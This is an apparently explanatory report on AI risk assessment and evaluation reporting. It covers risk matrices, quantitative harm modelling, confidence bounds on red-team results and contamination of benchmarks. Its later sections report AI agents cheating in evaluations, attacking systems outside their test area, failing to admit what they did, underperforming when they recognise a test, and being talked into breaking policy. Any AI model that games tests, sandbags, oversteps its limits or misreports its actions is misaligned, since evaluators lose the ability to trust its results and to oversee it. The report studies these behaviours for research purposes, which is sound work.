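An organisation that tackled its "high" risks first would start with B, although A is over 40% worse. Such errors arise because expected loss in the medium cells can be anything from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both the low and high cells. A risk in the low cell is never worse than one in the high cell, because expected loss is at most 0.25 in the low cell and at least 0.25 in the high cell. Narrower bands would make the errors smaller but not eliminate them, because risks with equal expected loss lie along a curve and the cells are rectangles.

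Cox described a second weakness, poor resolution. If risks are spread evenly over the small matrix, only one random pair in eight consists of a low and a high risk, and only those pairs have a guaranteed ranking. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on a management blog, quotes Cox's estimate that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

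The matrix makes more errors when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as they often are. Another post by Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking risks at random can then beat the matrix. For example, suppose each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk with probability 0.35 and severity 0.40 as low, although its expected loss is 0.14. It rates one with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 as medium, although its expected loss is only 0.065. Every medium risk on this list has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix ranks each such pair backwards.

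These cases are constructed, so they don't establish how often real organisations go wrong. But the fault isn't limited to homemade grids. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example of Cox's in which a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

Cox also objected that the inputs are ambiguous. A flaw in a medical chatbot might usually waste a patient's time but very occasionally contribute to a death. One assessor will rate the usual outcome and another the worst, and the matrix doesn't specify which is right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, avoided this choice by having the experts spread their probability for each risk over severity levels from negligible to catastrophic, each described in detail. An expert could record a large chance of minor harm and a small chance of disaster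 in the same answer.

### What "likely" means

Matrices often label their bands with words such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely". People attach different probabilities to these words, and a glossary may not fix this. Eight to Late cites research by David Budescu and colleagues on the wording of reports from the UN's climate panel. They found that interpretations could vary hugely even when readers had specific guidelines on what the terms meant.

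Two assessors can agree that a risk is "likely" when one means 60% and the other means 90%. They can also disagree over whether to call a risk "possible" or "likely" when both mean 50%. Printing the probability range beside the word, as in "likely (70% to 85%)", takes almost no effort and reveals both problems.

### Capability thresholds as ratings

Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, mostly rate risk by what a model can do. In their safety frameworks, they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify which safeguards apply when a model crosses one. The resulting rating has two values, above or below the threshold, however elaborate the tests behind it.

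*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, examines one of OpenAI's risk thresholds. A model crosses it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI specifies the baseline year and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how the reader interprets "meaningful". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, one reader could call the tenfold increase meaningful and another could call it negligible. SaferAI worries that a company can revise its interpretation internally when the threshold becomes inconvenient. It adds that most developers' practices are similar.

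The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found that their frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. California's Senate Bill 53 quantifies the severity of catastrophic risks but not their likelihood. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that "could plausibly contribute" to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

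Better wording would not answer a deeper objection, which is that the harm a capability causes also depends on who wants to misuse the model, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. A developer that measures only capability cannot show how much its safeguards reduce that harm, or whether they reduce it enough. Still, a developer can test capability before release, whereas it can observe little about attackers and victims. This is a good reason to keep capability tests as evidence and to look for a way to estimate harm from test scores.

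### Estimating harm step by step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose such a way. Their method, developed at SaferAI, begins with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, the expected harm in a year is then:

> number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

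In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 50%, the success rate from 5% to 8%, and damage per success by 25%, the total rises to $72 million. That is 3.6 times as much, although no single factor has doubled. An assessment that considered one capability at a time could easily miss this increase, and errors in estimating each factor would multiply in the same way.

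The modellers break the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. Each step has a probability that assumes the previous steps have succeeded, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The modellers first estimate every factor without AI, using incident reports and past cases. They once tested an expert reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three.

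Modellers then need experts to link test scores to risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, notes that no cybersecurity benchmark translates its scores into concrete threats such as autonomous ransomware attacks. The modellers show the experts a benchmark task and ask, in effect, "If this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is this kind of attacker to complete this step with its help?" Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the resulting ranges and recalculates the total each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This gives a spread of possible annual damage instead of one figure.

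*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, made estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. SaferAI estimates that a single scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, so the team used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight.

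In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Where AI appeared to reduce risk, this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered the average even when those experts expected little change.

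### How many steps should a model have?

Splitting an attack into more steps makes each question narrower, and experts told SaferAI that they found narrow questions easier. It also shows which step stops most attackers, and so where defenders might spend their money. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed model will omit some routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. They also acknowledge that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that multiplying the estimates gives a figure for an attack that none of them had in mind.

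A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that experts would do better to estimate total damage directly, because the model leaves out how attackers and victims react. Attackers multiply when attacks become profitable, and victims improve their defences when losses mount. An expert estimating the total might take these reactions into account. The commenter also disagreed that it is a merit if experts agree on narrow questions. If they agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the model, and using it hides their uncertainty.

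SaferAI replied that experts asked for the total may each picture a different scenario, and that a single total cannot show where the risk comes from. It cited older research that favours breaking questions down, but conceded that it had not compared the two approaches on its own scenarios, which it said it would like to do. Until somebody makes that comparison, a sensible modeller would ask for both the total and the parts, and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

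Dependence between the factors also makes them harder to combine. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI triples both the number of attackers and their success rate or changes neither. Successful attacks then increase fivefold on average (halfway between one and nine). Treating the two factors as independent gives only a fourfold increase, because each factor doubles on average. Modelling the dependence means estimating more quantities, and their number grows quickly. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

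### False precision and checkable ranges

Critics suspect that these calculations make guesses look more reliable than they are. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts doubted whether the available data justified complex models. Extra detail could create "a false sense of accuracy", with results that depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. No one has been able to check a model of AI catastrophe against a record of actual catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would make such a check possible.

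The list of scenarios is also incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that assessing the risk from frontier AI takes more than assigning probabilities to known events, because nobody can list all the relevant ones. Adding up the modelled scenarios therefore tends to give a lower bound on the risk, which can show that the risk is too high but not that a model is safe.

SaferAI begins its answer with nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to accident risk, and events of this kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year. Because the assumptions were written down, reviewers could criticize and improve them one at a time.

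Explicit numbers also make it easier to show publicly that a prediction was wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. In one testable forecast, a SaferAI model predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise when AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws. Security firms should be able to observe that rise.

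This is a good reply for frequent harms such as ransomware, though even there attackers, defenders and AI models all change at once, so an estimate could match the outcome by luck. It is much weaker for biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that decades of incident data exist for cyberattacks but little exists in biology, where estimates of AI's effect depend critically on expert panels. The panels' ranges can still show where experts disagree, but there may be no outcome to check them against for many years. SaferAI has not yet validated even its cyber models against real incidents. For now, the numbers are better suited to comparing defences than to deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, because two risk models may give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same defence first.

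### When a coarse rating is enough

A coarse rating is enough when every risk that could plausibly receive it deserves the same response. A government can send all hiring tools for closer inspection without first estimating the damage each will do. A team with 50 possible problems and one afternoon can use a risk matrix to set aside the trivial ones. Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends matrices on these grounds and adds that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also points out that Cox wanted matrices "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", rather than abolished.

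When a coarse label covers cases that need different responses, it does not show which response a case needs. If two risks are both rated "medium" but one has ten times the expected loss of the other, the rating does not help divide a budget between them. Labels also cannot be added up. If a product has 20 independent "low" risks, each with a 5% chance of causing a serious incident this year, the chance of at least one such incident is 64%. When a release depends on whether assistance is "meaningful", whoever interprets that word decides whether the release goes ahead.

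Even an imprecise numerical estimate can be enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator will tolerate expected damage of up to $1 billion a year from one type of attack. An estimate of $20 million to $200 million is very imprecise, but the whole range is below the limit. If the estimate is $300 million to $3 billion, the limit falls within the range, so the regulator needs either better evidence or a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Rating both risks "high" would hide this difference. Publishing the likelihood and severity estimates beside the label avoids this and lets readers apply their own thresholds.

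## How much detail must test results show?

A single test score can mislead readers just as a label like "medium" can. Suppose software that sorts insurance claims gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, an accuracy of 95%. If 900 of the claims are in English and 100 are in Spanish, it may have sorted 873 of the English claims correctly (97%) and 77 of the Spanish ones (77%). It would then get Spanish claims wrong almost eight times as often as English ones, and Spanish claims would account for nearly half of the errors despite being a tenth of the cases. An insurer that receives equal numbers of each should expect an accuracy of 87%, but it could not work this out from the overall score.

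Testers can publish their results at four levels of detail.

| Level | What the tester publishes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | One figure for the whole test | Whether the system beats a threshold or a rival on average |
| Breakdown | A score and number of cases for each group or type of task | Who fares worse, and what to expect from a different mix of cases |
| Item results | The system's answer and score on each test item | The tester's arithmetic, faulty questions and breakdowns the tester didn't try |
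| Transcripts | Everything the system read, wrote and did | How it reached each answer, and whether it cheated or did harm on the way |

### What an average leaves out

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its score without improving the system.

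An average also depends on a judgment about what matters. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, gives a task about sports the same weight in its overall score as one about cause and effect. Even a fair average may lead to the wrong decision. One AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists, but the individual errors are a reason to use both.

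Equal scores can also reflect different weaknesses. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic puzzles. Their results varied more between table problems than between logic puzzles, but were more consistent when the models repeated the same table problem. A correct answer to a logic puzzle was therefore a weaker sign that the model would solve it again.

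### How far testers can divide the results

Like New York's impact ratios, scores become less reliable as the groups get smaller. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, a plausible range for its accuracy on similar questions.

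The same calculation gives 96% to 98% for the English insurance claims and 68% to 84% for the Spanish ones. These ranges are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the tester splits the Spanish claims into ten types, with ten cases of each, and the software gets eight right for one type, the range is 49% to 94%. The software could be excellent at that type or wrong about half the time.

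Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Suppose a system serves 50 groups equally well, and a tester checks each for a difference at the conventional 5% significance level. If the checks are independent, the tester should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 92%. The usual correction divides the 5% level by the number of checks, which gives 0.1% here. This prevents most false alarms, but a real gap must then be about 50% larger for the tester to be likely to detect it.

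Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important groups in advance where possible, correcting for the number of comparisons, and testing a large and varied set of cases. *Rigor in AI* (2025) likewise favours recording the planned analysis before running it, which makes it harder to publish results only for the groups that look good. Testers can also collect more cases from small groups. With 500 claims in each language, the Spanish interval would shrink from about 16 percentage points to about seven. The tester could still calculate a realistic overall score by weighting each language by its share of real claims.

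### What a clean result proves

Safety testers often hope to find no failures at all. A system with no failures in 300 runs has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, suppose each run fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

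> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and a bound of one in a billion needs about three billion. Dividing the runs among groups weakens the bound for each group. If the 300 runs are split equally among ten languages, each language has 30 runs and a bound of about 10%.

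Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still fail once in 174 requests. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would get a clean result 59% of the time. A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures, since a model with a 1% failure rate would get one only 0.5% of the time. Kaur wants developers to publish the upper bound on the failure rate instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

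The rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Benchmark writers often reword a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose the prompts come in families of 25, and results within each family have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard approximation, 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

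Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to make such corrections. Anthropic reported that, for four of 328 prompts, Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful answer, but not how often a user would receive one. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

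Each trial by skilled attackers can reveal more than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so even one failure is useful evidence that a model is acceptable. If the campaign broke both kinds of model equally often, its failure would be no evidence. Testers should therefore publish how the same method performed against a model they knew to be unsafe. They should also count a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert adapts each attempt to the previous ones.

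### Nine fields for incomplete demographic data

A breakdown can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits using US census survey data. Each audit compared five ways of building a prediction model and recommended one under a fixed rule. Four of the five were meant to reduce unfairness or make the model more robust. Tomar then hid the race and sex of some or all of the people from the training process and checked whether the recommendation changed.

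The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases when Tomar hid the labels. It changed in 53.8% of comparisons when Tomar kept all the data and reran the audits with a different random seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices. The reruns also used different samples of people, so the 53.8% reflects more than randomness in the software. Tomar concludes only that hiding the labels mattered less than rerunning the whole audit. The higher figure is more worrying, because a company has little reason to follow a recommendation that would probably change on a second attempt, unless the competing methods are almost equally good.

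Four other figures also looked different in context:

- With no race or sex labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases. Two of the fairness methods had produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the software chose between identical models by alphabetical order. Counting them as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.
- One method adjusts each group's cut-off to equalise error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it worsened a result for combined groups, such as women of one race. But the audit's own rule would have rejected nearly all of these models as too inaccurate. Among the rest the figure was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from a baseline of 55%.
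- Under the same method, the hardest-hit group typically lost 7.6 percentage points more accuracy than the population. Ordinary reruns produced a difference of 5.6 points, partly because the largest loss among a dozen small groups will look large by chance. On a measure that gave equal weight to both kinds of correct answer, the loss was below the baseline.
- The method changed which group was worst off in 73.4% of the cases with a worse result for combined groups, against 58.4% for reruns. This 15-point difference was the only one of the five effects to survive.

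Tomar proposes nine disclosures to prevent these mistakes.

| What the audit must disclose | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Every method it could have recommended | Mistaking a change in the options for a real effect |
| 2. The selection rule, including accuracy limits and tie-breakers | Counting models the auditor would reject |
| 3. Which methods made identical predictions | Treating a new name as a new model |
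| 4. How much the result changes on a rerun with complete labels | Blaming missing data for ordinary variation |
| 5. How many people have known and unknown labels | Taking the completeness of the data on trust |
| 6. Whether some groups' labels are missing more often | Assuming that all groups lost data equally |
| 7. Gaps between combined groups | Missing harm behind a gain by race or sex alone |
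| 8. Accuracy for the worst-off group and for everyone | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| 9. Which group is worst off, and how often that changes | Treating a shifting result as stable |

New York's law already requires much of what fields 5, 7 and 8 cover. The first three fields matter only when an audit chooses between methods, so they would add little to an audit of one finished hiring tool. The rerun in field 4 is more widely useful, because any auditor whose procedure involves random choices can repeat the procedure without collecting more demographic data. But all the evidence comes from one set of simulated audits, and Tomar has not yet tested whether regulators understand reports better with these fields.

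### Publishing every item

Burnell and colleagues made an early case for publishing a system's result on every test item. They cited an analysis finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Without the result for each item, outsiders who want to investigate a new question must accept the published score or pay to repeat the test. Burnell and colleagues also recommended releasing information about each item, including labels for features that might affect performance.

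Results for each question make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 89. Their confidence intervals overlap. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus six more, the difference is unlikely to be luck, since all six extra answers would go to the same model only about one time in 32 if the models were equally good. But if the second model reached the same total by getting 16 questions right that the first missed and missing ten that the first got right, the difference could easily be luck.

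Item results can also expose faulty questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares models' success on each item with their scores on the rest of the test. If strong models do worse on an item than weaker ones, the item may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. The paper found some weak items even in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test that experts had reviewed.

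The same paper examined a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. For example, given that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice, models had to deduce that Emily is afraid of mice. When the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, items with the same answer largely fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all the "wolf" items were in another. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals each model tended to name, which could not have been seen from an average score.

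Burnell and colleagues pointed to HELM, a broad test of language models whose creators had released results for every item. Since then, the programming leaderboards SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release full logs, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who study AI agents. OpenEval, an archive built for the 2026 paper on item-level data, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. But much of this progress comes from researchers who chose to share, and official guidance remains voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand "where possible", which they can do only if the benchmark's owner gives them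 access.

### Reading the transcripts

An AI agent may take thousands of steps before it gives an answer, but an item result records only whether the answer was right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators also need the record of those steps. A programming agent scores zero whether it fails through a small typing error or by deleting a branch of the codebase, although the two failures pose different risks.

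They tested 13 models on the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent acts as a customer service worker and must follow company policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then examined the transcripts and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had correct answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score, which is the share of tasks an agent completes in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents had on average succeeded on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Because they began with tasks that agents failed, they may have missed faults that let agents pass too easily.

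GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the transcripts also showed that simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. An airline would want to know this before letting either model issue refunds.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut it found may not exist. They are answering the objection that outcomes are what matter, and that an agent deserves credit for finding an unexpected shortcut. If an agent finds the answers online, for example, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on work that has no published answers. CAISI, a US government centre, used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests, according to its report *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

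Evaluators need such tools because transcripts can be very long. *Transect* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, analyses one evaluation with almost 13 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it. An AI assistant can classify the agent's behaviour much faster, but an evaluator could keep changing the instructions until the assistant gives the result they want. The Transect software therefore lets users save their categories and settings so that others can repeat the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues also want people to check a sample of the AI's classifications, preferably one that the evaluator did not use to refine the instructions.

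### The costs of detail

Detailed results can reveal facts about individuals. If a hiring audit lists two applicants in a group and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that a particular person in that group applied can tell that the person was rejected. Deleting the row doesn't help if readers can subtract the other groups' figures from the total. A file with one row per applicant is riskier, because age, job and location may together identify someone even when names are removed. Auditors can merge small groups in the published results and let vetted researchers examine the original rows, but merging may hide the disparity that the audit should find.

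Developers may train later models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which can ruin the test. ISED recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, since developers can also generate imitations of the published ones. Testers can then compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. The 2026 paper on item-level data accepts private questions and delayed release, but argues that publishing items also helps developers remove them from training data. This only works if developers want to do so. NIST has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

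A compromise is to publish each item's number and score without its text. Readers could still compare two models item by item and find items that strong models fail unusually often. They would need the text to learn what was wrong with those items.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A test of biological weapons knowledge may contain correct instructions, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help others repeat it. ISED advises testers to withhold such material from the public and instead describe how they built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless invented examples. The developer may still need the full findings to fix the problem.

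A very long report can also make the important result hard to find. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common record that lets readers trace an overall score to its evidence, with different views for researchers and other readers. Its monitoring tool covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and has revealed systematic gaps in what testers report. Most readers need only an overall score and a breakdown by groups chosen in advance, with the number of cases and an interval for each. Results for individual items can go in a separate file, and transcripts can go to people able to analyse them. Testers have little reason to omit the counts, even from a one-page summary, because "77 of 100" takes hardly more space than "77%".

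## What can a benchmark score prove in an audit?

A score published with its counts and interval still describes only how a system did on one test, and an auditor usually wants to conclude something wider. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help a novice make a chemical weapon. Its evidence is that the model got 20% on a chemistry benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), and the company treats 50% as the danger line. The conclusion follows only if five things are true:

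1. The questions represent the help a novice would need.
2. The testers got the model to do its best.
3. The model had not already seen the answers, and it reached its own by the intended route.
4. The public will use the same model, with the same tools, instructions and safeguards.
5. Models that score below 50% are safe in this respect, and models above it are not.

Clumsy prompting can lower a benchmark score, and leaked answers can raise it. An auditor should worry most about whichever error benefits the company. That is clumsy prompting in a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, and leaked answers in a test of competence, such as reading medical scans.

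### What the questions measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support such claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and a language model. A language model and then human reviewers removed papers that did not introduce a new test of ability, which left 445. Twenty-nine experts coded these papers for what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

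Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". So only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because agreement averaged 0.52 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers.

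Some of the flaws would matter greatly in an audit. All the questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks came from whatever data were easily available, as did some of the questions in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a set structure, such as a data file. A model that can explain how to make a poison but formats its answer badly would score zero and falsely appear safe.

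The papers Bean and colleagues reviewed run only to 2024, so they can't show whether benchmark makers have since improved. Two earlier studies raised similar doubts. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rated 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy for others to repeat. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety.

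A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate with capability. A more capable model may really be better at noticing a harmful request, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But the score is then poor evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two checks that psychologists devised in the 1950s. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If two honesty tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An auditor who saw only the 0.81 might think the tests confirmed each other. Only a clearly higher correlation would suggest that they share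 something else, and that might be a similar question format rather than honesty.

### Getting the model to do its best

A tester who fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model may have asked badly. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability through methods such as better prompts, suitable tools, extra training and repeated attempts.

Repetition alone can change an audit's conclusion, because a safeguard that looks strong against a casual user can look weak against someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, lists a 2.9% chance that a single attempt to get round the biological weapons safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will work. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 of them would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

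Testers can also measure what people achieve with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum describes a biological weapons test in which novices simulate the main steps, with and without access to the model, and the testers compare their success. This is closer to the real risk than a set of questions, but the result still depends on the novices' skill and how long they have. A test that lasts a weekend shows little about what a determined person could do with the model in three months.

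Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role others expected them to play in if-then commitments. An example of such a commitment is a developer's promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. If the test underrates the model, the developer can release it without those safeguards and still keep the promise as written.

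A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might underperform on dangerous tasks, or follow rules it would break in ordinary use. A larger sample would not correct this, because every item would carry the same bias. Auditors can make the tasks more like real work and compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive.

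### Leaked answers and shortcuts

MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, shows how a benchmark becomes less informative as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The test is now saturated, meaning that even a large gain in ability could add only two or three points. A score of 99% would be a worrying sign of contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, because the model would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

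Saturation matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. Full marks on an easy test show that a model has at least that much ability, but leave its upper limit unknown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

An AI agent can also find the answers during the test. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this and other shortcuts in its hacking tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat. Some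 searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

AISI had set up one test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Asking models afterwards was little help, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. It notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

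The AI tools that help with this reading miss a lot. Meta's HackBench consists of 169 records of research agents at work. The records average 264 commands each, and typically only one command in a record is a cheat. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the best model scored 64.88 out of 100 for locating the cheats. This F1 score combines the share of flagged commands that were cheats with the share of cheats found. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss about a third of the cheats, and about a third of its flags would be false.

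*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by planting opportunities to cheat. The tester knows where each trap is, so software can detect whether the agent used it. The method reliably counts cheating that uses those traps, but agents may also find shortcuts that the tester didn't plant.

### What a ranking of cheats supports

Gray Swan directly measures cheating, which is a nuisance in other tests. Its tracker, launched at the start of December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a rate of 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 computing environments, with five repeats of each variant.

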